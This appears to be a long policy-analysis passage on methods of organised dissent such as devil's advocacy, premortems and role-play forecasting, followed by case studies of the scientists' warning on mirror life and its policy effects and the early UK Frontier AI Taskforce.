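It is much less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, though those groups took longer to write a plan. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry left them better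 placed for the long term than either alternative. They also liked it best, contrary to earlier experiments. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, had already traced part of the confusion to the tasks. In much of the early research, people had to learn to predict a number from several cues, which has a right answer but involves no plan that anyone would want to defend.

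Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the studies to try to settle the dispute. His second meta-analysis (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an "expert" approach, in which the group receives an unchallenged recommendation. The support for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, however, reports that both techniques had an advantage over the expert approach.

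Unchallenged recommendations and friendly consensus are weak baselines for comparison. Most organisations already review their plans in some way, and these experiments don't show how much a devil's advocate would add to a competent review. They do suggest that having some organised opposition matters more than the form it takes. A small red team can reasonably choose devil's advocacy, because that doesn't require writing a second plan.

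### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that people can get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the set-up of one of her experiments. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the devil's advocate mostly prompted thoughts that supported their initial view.

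Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to hold the assigned view, and one known to reject it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which compared an assigned critic with no critic, whereas Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a real one. But the result raises a doubt about red teams, whose members are appointed as critics. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the argument was less stimulating than someone who simply disagreed, so the official role seems to weaken the effect of dissent. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision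 Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

A sponsor can reduce the problem by recruiting people who already doubt the plan, and by letting them drop any objection they don't believe. For the seabed licence, that might mean an oceanographer who has criticised the plume model in print. But a sincere critic may also have a stake in the decision, which would make them a poor choice because they wouldn't be independent. Nemeth's measures also don't show whether the extra thinking led to the right answer, since people can produce many good ideas about a problem and still choose badly.

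### The premortem

In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, the psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. In his version, everyone first writes down possible reasons alone, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

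Klein cites one study in support of the premortem, a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that Klein misdescribes it. The experiment found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Klein writes that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30 per cent, but Mitchell's team only counted the reasons and did not assess their quality.

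Newer work has the same limitation. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams helped by a network of AI agents listed an average of 21.1 risks from AI, compared with 15.6 for control teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later ones, such as social and economic harms. The result is encouraging because people most often overlook those harms. Still, a longer list takes more time to read and is only useful if the additional risks are real.

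In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested how the premortem affects people's confidence in a plan. According to Collins, they asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu, under five conditions. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. Confidence rose again after the students proposed solutions, and the premortem group's rose most.

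Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. The drop was large, at 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, those working alone lost about as much confidence as those working in groups, but with so few participants the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

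Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) therefore proposes judging such techniques by calibration: people who say they are 80 per cent sure should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose managers are 90 per cent sure of each of 100 plans, and 70 succeed. A premortem that lowers their confidence to 70 per cent corrects the error, but one that lowers it to 50 per cent makes them underconfident by as much as they were overconfident before. An experiment that records only the fall in confidence cannot show whether calibration improved.

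*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest of these studies, also found a side effect. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, but they also tended to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team reviewing an official plan might behave differently. But an explanation such as "the current was stronger than expected" lets a regulator avoid responsibility. The Ministry of Defence's rule of tracing each cause back to a decision in the plan should help to prevent this.

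Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, based on a real project, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding those that had come as a surprise in the real project. Although the experiment used only one case, it came close to testing the kind of detection that matters for frontier risks, because the panel could compare each team's list with what the original planners had missed.

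There is less evidence that premortems improve what people do afterwards. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using either a premortem or the standard military way of reviewing a plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that ran premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams named 17.8 reasons why their game might fail, many of them related to its complexity, and 16.7 remedies. Few teams then made their game simpler. The study had no comparison group, but it is a clear example of teams identifying problems and then doing little about them.

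Contractors at Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex, used premortems for almost eight years. EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 of them and judged the technique a great help in identifying risks. Unlike most of the experiments, these premortems dealt with real projects and budgets. But the reviewers had already singled out the practice as a success.

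### Role-play and expert judgement

Some assumptions are about what other people will do. A regulator may assume that a mining company will report a problem promptly, or a government may assume that a rival will sign a treaty. Researchers have compared forecasts of such behaviour with what people actually did.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts, disguised so that participants would not recognise them. In the role-plays, each participant, usually a student, received a part, read a description of the conflict, and negotiated with the other characters until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted the group's decision as its forecast. Other participants read the same material and used only their own judgement to pick the most likely outcome from the same list of possible decisions. Game theorists, who study strategic choices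 mathematically, also made forecasts.

The 158 role-plays predicted the real decision 64 per cent of the time. Game theorists were right in 37 per cent of their 99 forecasts, and people using unaided judgement were right in 28 per cent of their 207. Random guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Critics of the study suggested that game theorists might do better with other kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of the types that game theorists had chosen to forecast in their own research. He also left out one of the original six, in which the opposing sides did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight.

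| Conflict | Chance | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists protest over state funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Sale of appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
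| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than game theory, the chance of it being more accurate in all eight would be (1/2)^8, or about 0.004, which is the probability Green reports. The figures for single conflicts are much less certain. Only ten groups role-played the takeover, and four of them were right, which is consistent with a true rate from about 17 to 69 per cent.

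The comparison was unequal in effort, because the 2002 study needed 933 people for its 158 role-plays, or about six per forecast, whereas a single judge could make a forecast alone. A vote among six judges would be a fairer comparison, but voting helps only if the right answer is popular. Most of the unaided novices chose the right answer in just two of the eight conflicts, while most of the role-play groups reached it in six. Green got seven right by combining the role-play groups' forecasts.

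The choice of cases can also be criticised. There were only eight, Green chose the new ones himself, and much of the earlier data came from his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong. *Role Playing*, Armstrong's review of this earlier work, reported that role-play forecasts were correct 56 per cent of the time and unaided judgement 16 per cent, but these results overlap with Green's and do not independently confirm them. Some of the case descriptions also drew on people who already knew the outcome, or on articles written with knowledge of it, so they may have contained hints. However, all the forecasters read the same descriptions, so hints could explain the gap only if they helped role-players more than the others.

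Green tested another possible bias by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Compared with the game theorists' forecasts, role-play reduced errors by 49 per cent in the first group and 45 per cent in the second, so its advantage did not come from picking cases that were unusually hard for them. Green replied to commentators on the first study in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), where he held that their concerns did not threaten his preference for role-play. Armstrong went further in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), arguing that the design had favoured the game theorists. He was not a neutral judge, but his argument has some support, since only 21 of the 558 experts Green approached took part and they could skip any conflict they found unsuitable.

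Game theorists with under five years in the field forecast correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those with more experience. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, all using unaided judgement. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

Imagining the other side's point of view also does little to help people predict its decisions. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 second-year university students to put themselves in the place of each party in nine conflicts. Their predictions were right 31 and 33 per cent of the time respectively, against 28 per cent for chance. Novices who acted out the same conflicts together reached 60 per cent. The benefit seems to come from the interaction,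 because one person thinking alone does not foresee how offers, refusals and irritation accumulate.

Few people would guess this result. Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answer was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for students in a role-play.

For a frontier risk, role-play can test only the part of a plan that depends on human choices. Students playing the regulator and the mining company might well show that the company will dispute the sensor readings instead of stopping its machine, but they cannot show how far the sediment will drift.

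### Why mixed groups waste what they know

Page's identity shows what a group can gain when its members know different things, but their knowledge helps only if they share it. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a task, now known as the hidden profile, to test whether group members share what they know.

Suppose three officials are deciding on the mining licence, and ten facts of equal weight bear on the decision. Four favour granting it, and all three officials know them. The other six count against it, and each official knows a different two. Each official therefore sees four facts for the licence and two against, and wants to grant it. If they pool everything they know, they have six facts against and four in favour, and should refuse.

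Groups are bad at pooling information that is scattered among their members. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies with 3,189 groups, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer when the information was scattered than when every member had all of it. In discussion, groups mentioned more of the facts that everyone already knew than of those that only one person knew, a very large difference of two standard deviations. Groups that brought out more of the scattered facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether they met in person or communicated by computer.

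This is a serious problem for a task force of experts from many sectors, which exists to combine what different people know. If the oceanographer and the loss adjuster spend the meeting on facts that both read in the briefing, the group doesn't benefit from their different expertise. A chair can ask each member to write down before the meeting what they know that the others probably don't, and can read out every item before anyone states a preference. The meta-analysis supports the aim of getting members to share this information, but it did not test this procedure.

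Early disagreement also seems to help, although Stasser and Titus found no benefit from it in their original experiment. In a later experiment, 135 three-person groups chose among job candidates. Groups whose members started with different favourites solved the task more often than groups whose members agreed, even when nobody's first choice was right. Dissent may therefore help mainly because the others have to explain themselves and so mention facts they would have left out, and less because the dissenter is right.

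### Experts against forecasters

A group solving a hidden profile can recognise the answer once its members have shared what they know, but a group assessing frontier risks cannot. The best evidence of what happens when well-informed people disagree about these risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

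The experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's forecasts. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which the AI experts put at 3 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.38 per cent.

Months of organised argument did not produce agreement, even though the participants were paid to persuade and had no plan of their own to defend. Nobody can yet say which group was right, and one of them may have been right not to change its view. But a sponsor who expects a mixed task force to agree on a probability for a frontier risk is likely to be disappointed.

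Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The median AI expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups predicted too late a date, and a team that combined them would have done so too.

### What exercises improve

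Health services run more emergency exercises than almost anyone else, and researchers have studied these exercises for decades. In their 2017 review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina and colleagues found that exercises tend to improve participants' knowledge of emergency plans and their confidence in responding, and often expose gaps in the plans. But most of the studies relied on participants' own reports, usually collected soon after the exercise. Very few measured how people or organisations performed in a real emergency.

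Later work by the same group looked at a real emergency, questioning health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in an exercise beforehand felt better prepared than those who had not, but this doesn't show that they responded better. Hospitals may also send their keenest staff to exercises, and those staff might have felt better prepared anyway.

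Researchers generally count it as a success when health exercises raise participants' confidence and when premortems lower it. Both judgements can be right, since a nurse who has practised triage has good reason to be more confident, while a minister who has just read a plan for a new disease usually has good reason to be less so. But an exercise about a frontier risk can easily mix practising skills with testing a plan, and leave officials more confident in a plan that nobody has properly challenged. Organisers should ask participants for specific predictions before and after, such as how many hours a hospital's oxygen would last, and check them against the facts.

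### From student groups to senior managers

Much of this research used students, but people in senior jobs evidently make the same kinds of error, and at least some of the same remedies work on them. Game theorists and naval officers forecast no better than undergraduates. Experienced engineers still found more of the hidden risks in the torpedo project when they used a premortem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, which two minutes of training significantly reduced.

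Laboratory experiments are least realistic about power and careers. A student who criticises a plan risks some awkwardness, while an official who does the same may lose a promotion. The experiments could therefore underrate devil's advocates. An assigned critic is a poor substitute for a sincere one in a laboratory, where disagreeing carries little risk, but in a ministry the assignment may be the only thing that allows a sincere critic to speak. Nemeth's experiments did not test this possibility, but it is a good reason to keep formal red teams and choose their members for the views they actually hold.

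A bigger limitation is that these experiments use problems whose answers are already known. In a hidden profile, the group already has every fact it needs, and in the torpedo case the risks had already come to light. Such experiments test whether a method gets people to say what they know and to see what follows from it. This is valuable for a frontier risk because many flaws in a plan can be found that way. For example, someone at the regulator probably knows that nobody has the power to stop the machine. But if no one knows how sediment behaves at that depth, a meeting won't reveal it, however it is organised. The right outcome then is a decision to measure it, and none of these experiments scored groups on whether they recognised that they needed to.

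Student experiments also reveal little about whether people act on what they learn, because students rarely have anything to change afterwards. Two stories from the role-play literature suggest how hard acting on a result can be. Armstrong recounts that senior American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that a limited campaign would fail. The president and his advisers chose a limited campaign anyway. In New Zealand, executives of the electricity company Contact Energy played their new competitors before a market reform in 1999. The characters behaved so differently from what the executives believed about the market that the executives ignored the result. Contact's own manager told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". But people retell stories like these because the role-play turned out to be right, and they don't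 retell the ones where it was wrong.

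## Scientists examine mirror life, 2024–2026

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Because it does not exist, the scientists who examined it had no known answer to check their conclusions against, unlike most researchers who test organised dissent. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a short article in *Science*, that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them. The accepted manuscript had a stronger title, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. The 38 authors also released a 299-page technical report.

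The group worked as a task force in every respect except that no government had given it a mandate. It convened itself with a private funder's help, and no official was obliged to read its findings or reply to them.

### Handedness and the argument for danger

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

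A mirror bacterium should function as well on its own as its ordinary counterpart, because all its parts would still fit each other, but they would fit badly with the molecules of other living things. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared this to the way her left glove won't fit her right hand. Enzymes, immune sensors and most antibiotics work by binding to molecules of a particular shape, and many of them could not bind to the mirror version.

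Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply in internal tissues until they killed the host. Adamala and colleagues feared that mirror bacteria could infect an unusually wide range of species, because they might not need the adaptations that ordinary pathogens use to infect a particular one.

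Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. With few enemies, mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops to infection. The group wrote that it "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, but gave no probability.

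### How the group came together

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the risks of biotechnology, took his concern to biosecurity specialists at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on threats to humanity. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the specialists brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) and Jack Szostak, a Nobel-prize-winning chemist at the University of Chicago, chaired the working group.

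Open Philanthropy and a new body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, supplied staff and money. The fund's donors included Open Philanthropy, Patrick Collison and the Packard and Moore foundations. The article's acknowledgements list funding for four authors: Esvelt, Matthew Nicotra, Sebastian Oehm and James Smith. JCVI states in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that neither it nor the staff involved received funding for the research. Smith and Oehm both give JCVI as an affiliation, so this appears to conflict with the acknowledgements unless JCVI does not count them as staff.

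The authors worked in nine countries, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024). Their fields included synthetic biology, microbial ecology, biosecurity, the search for life on other planets, and the physiology and immunology of humans, animals and plants. Two members later wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

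The analysis separated four questions: whether anyone could build a mirror bacterium, how the defences of humans, animals and plants would respond to it, whether it could spread in the wild, and whether safeguards or countermeasures would work. Nineteen of the 38 authors contributed to the technical report. Jaspreet Pannu wrote the first draft of the article, and a core group of six revised it before the others commented. Signing therefore did not mean that an author had independently judged every question; a plant biologist, for example, may not have checked the chemistry.

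Some members had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Adamala told Zimmer that success would have meant "a second tree of life". George Church, a Harvard geneticist, had promoted the idea in *Regenesis*, which he wrote with Ed Regis. Their stake in the question gave these members a reason to look for flaws in the argument that mirror cells would be dangerous, though such a stake would normally count against a reviewer.

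### The assumptions it tested

*Regenesis* presented mirror life as a contained system that would not interact with other life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, an article on how to govern such research. That made mirror life seem harmless. The group started from much the same biological fact but reached the opposite conclusion, because an organism that other life cannot interact with also escapes the immune systems and predators that would keep it in check. Church, who co-wrote *Regenesis*, signed the group's warning.

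Others had seen the danger before. The group cites a 1992 comment in *Science* and a 2010 *Wired* article with a headline about mirror-image cells that could "kill us all". Scientists still took early steps towards mirror cells. Nobody had yet combined immunology, ecology and plant science in one analysis of the consequences.

A second reassuring assumption was that mirror organisms would starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The group found that nutrients without handedness are plentiful enough for common bacteria to grow in many natural environments, including inside possible hosts. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist in the group, suspected that a mirror bacterium would grow slowly in a human body, but that slow growth would be enough if nothing stopped it.

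The group also rejected the idea that engineers could make mirror bacteria safe by designing them to depend on a substance found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could repeat the work without including it. The group did not expect new medicines to solve the problem either, because mirror antibiotics might protect some patients but could not be used to treat the world's soils and oceans.

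Most members were sceptical at first, and no single experiment changed their minds. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist, told Zimmer that it took him a while to take the idea seriously. The members spent weeks searching the scientific literature for a reason to dismiss it. Cooper said they had all done their best "to shoot it down" and had failed.

The most direct evidence came from experiments published in 1993 and 2016, which showed that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally prepares proteins for inspection by immune cells, and that they do not reliably trigger antibodies. But a bacterium contains many kinds of molecule, and the immune system may recognise some of them. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that one branch of complement, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes, and some natural antimicrobial peptides are less sensitive to handedness.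 Fats on the bacterium's surface may also remain recognisable. Nobody knows whether the white blood cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill a mirror one.

Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said there was not enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be", according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The group showed that there was little evidence for the belief that mirror bacteria would be harmless, though it did not prove that they would be dangerous. By the standards of the Ministry of Defence's handbook, that belief would be an unsupported assumption. The group's finding is easier to defend than the bleakest scenarios, and it is valuable for deciding whether to create something that might be impossible to recall.

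### Objections and replies

Critics first questioned the biology. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called the concerns "very theoretical" and thought research bans were premature, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubted that mirror organisms would ever pose a significant threat.

Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues developed this criticism furthest in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 preprint that modelled how mirror organisms would compete with ordinary ones. They concluded that ecological dynamics "strongly limit" mirror organisms' ability to invade. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* interpreted the modelling as suggesting that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

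Five members of the group replied in July 2026, together with Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), who had co-written the technical report. In *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the preprint's summary was more reassuring than its models, many of which assumed that mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate.

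A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond have reached a steady population, so that they grow as fast as they die. They die at rate m from causes that would affect mirror bacteria equally, and at rate p from viruses, predators and rival microbes that mirror bacteria would escape. Their growth rate is therefore m + p. If mirror bacteria grow at a fraction f of that rate, because of their poorer diet, and die only at rate m, they spread when:

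f × (m + p) > m, or f > m / (m + p)

If viruses, predators and rivals cause no deaths (p = 0), mirror bacteria must grow faster than ordinary ones (f > 1) to spread, so any handicap in feeding keeps them out. If viruses, predators and rivals cause 60 per cent of deaths, mirror bacteria can spread as long as they grow more than 40 per cent as fast as ordinary ones.

In the preprint's models, mirror bacteria could invade when a predator ate only ordinary bacteria. Pla-Mauri and colleagues argued that this applied mainly to degraded ecosystems or to unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues answered that such predation is often the main cause of bacterial death in surface waters, living soils and host tissues. Their argument is stronger, because a model that leaves out the main advantage of mirror bacteria cannot show that they have no advantage. But they have not shown how large f would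 be for any real mirror bacterium, and a large enough handicap would still keep it out. The two sides now disagree mostly about where mirror bacteria could spread, and ecologists can study part of that question by measuring how ordinary bacteria die.

Critics also objected that the alarm came too early. Ellington compared the proposed restrictions to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, as placing mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The group itself put the capability at least a decade away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that the work would cost about half a billion dollars. Rules written so early may target the wrong techniques,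 and a project of that size would be hard to hide, which suggests that governments could wait.

The group replies that scientists lose less by giving up a distant goal than one they have nearly reached. RAND researchers add a stronger argument, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that there may be few reliable early signs and that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. The transistor is therefore a poor comparison, because societies can recover from cybercrime. But the argument for acting early depends on the harm being irreversible, so the dispute is again about biology. The argument supports an early decision not to build mirror organisms more clearly than it supports detailed controls on today's chemistry.

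Those controls worry researchers who study mirror molecules for medicine. Such molecules break down slowly in the body, so they might make long-lasting drugs. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) called for an urgent effort to bridge the divergent views. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* goes further and argues that the debate about dangers has neglected exciting opportunities in the bacteria themselves.

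The group replied that mirror proteins and RNA for research or treatment should face no new restrictions, and that most work on synthetic cells should continue. It thought chemists could make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. But the article also recommended preventing the production of certain large components of a mirror cell and considering checks on purchases of some mirror building blocks. In slides for the US National Academies, the group went further and said that research to establish "key enabling technologies" should not be funded or conducted either. How much useful research remains exempt will depend on which technologies those are.

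The choice of members can also be criticized. A funder concerned with catastrophic risks helped to assemble the group and paid some of its members. Zhu, Ellington and Gronvall are not among the authors, although the article cites work from Zhu's laboratory as a sign of progress. Because only people who accepted the conclusions signed the article, its author list cannot show whether anyone left the discussions unpersuaded. The group could have published a record of any dissent, which would have been more informative than another distinguished signature.

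However, the funder also chose people who were not already worried. The best evidence is that some members gave up their own research goals. Three authors work at institutions in mainland China, so this was not simply a Western effort to restrain a competitor. The group also invited experts to contribute arguments and evidence it had missed. Pla-Mauri and colleagues did so, and revised their preprint partly in response to members' comments, so some of the challenge missing inside the group took place in public.

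### From warning to policy

The first change came before the article appeared, when Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells. Unlike a task force advising a minister, they had the authority to make this change immediately.

Governments took notice quickly. In January 2025 the UK's Government Office for Science held an expert meeting chaired by the chief scientific adviser. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms, quotes the meeting's notes: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being." If that is right, officials who wait for conclusive evidence of those risks will not get it until someone has created mirror life. In the same month the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, set out questions about funding and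 oversight, and noted that some researchers thought a moratorium would be premature.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on governance in May 2025, and scientists met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The US National Academies were due to discuss where to draw red lines for research later that month, according to *Mirror Life* (2025). The group organised some of these meetings, so they are weaker evidence that others had taken up the issue than their number suggests. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, Smith arranged a series of international meetings as deputy director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The group's slides quote a report in *Science* that "no one argued" that the benefits outweighed the risks at a 2025 meeting held 50 years after the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

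Endorsements from bodies that the group did not run count for more. In September 2025 Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety backed the group's recommendations, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee mentioned the risks in a report that year. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from KZ24, reports that in 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers. The article also reports that British advisers were uncertain about the danger, since reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells.

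The firmest rule so far is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. A footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the first kind. Researchers and institutions that break the policy can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

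This is a condition of funding, not a general ban. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must report privately funded research of this kind each year, but the policy only "strongly" encourages the university to prevent or stop such work. Institutions without federal money don't have to report the research, though they may harm their chances of getting federal money later. Purely computational research is still mostly allowed.

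It is hard to say how much of this the group caused. A 2025 executive order had already required a new policy on dangerous pathogen research, and the concerns behind it grew after Covid-19. Without the *Science* article, the policy would very probably still exist but would probably not include the footnote, because mirror life was rarely discussed in policy debates before December 2024. However, the government gives no reason for including the footnote.

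The policy is also a test of whether restrictions will spread to useful research, as some fear. It names only the creation of mirror organisms, which leaves room for mirror drugs, but projects that "could potentially" lead to a prohibited result must go to a review board. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. Gronvall expected it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The policy's effect depends largely on the guidance that funding agencies must write.

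The White House released the policy on 28 July (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still stated in a RAND paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, that governments had not articulated policy responses. That was already out of date for research funding, but 虎嗅网 noted in September that no government had passed a law against creating mirror life. According to the American policy, stopping all such research by US entities would take a statute. That statute would not apply to laboratories abroad, so RAND's proposed strategy makes engagement with other scientific powers, especially China, its first priority.

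## Government task forces on frontier AI, 2023–2026

Unlike the scientists who examined mirror life, the British and American task forces on advanced AI had an official mandate and senior politicians to report to. The British task force hired researchers to test AI models, while the American Super Intelligence Force of 2026 is mainly a committee of senior officials that coordinates policy.

### The UK Frontier AI Taskforce

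Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor, became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. (A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses.) The UK government promised the Taskforce an initial £100 million and the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured the country's Covid-19 vaccines (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, who could act on what the Taskforce found.

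In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth gave the mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Without a neutral third party, he argued, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The mission named no particular belief or decision to test, so it did not give the team the "exam question" that the Ministry of Defence wants every red team to have. But the government could hardly test anything at the time. When Hogarth arrived, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience.

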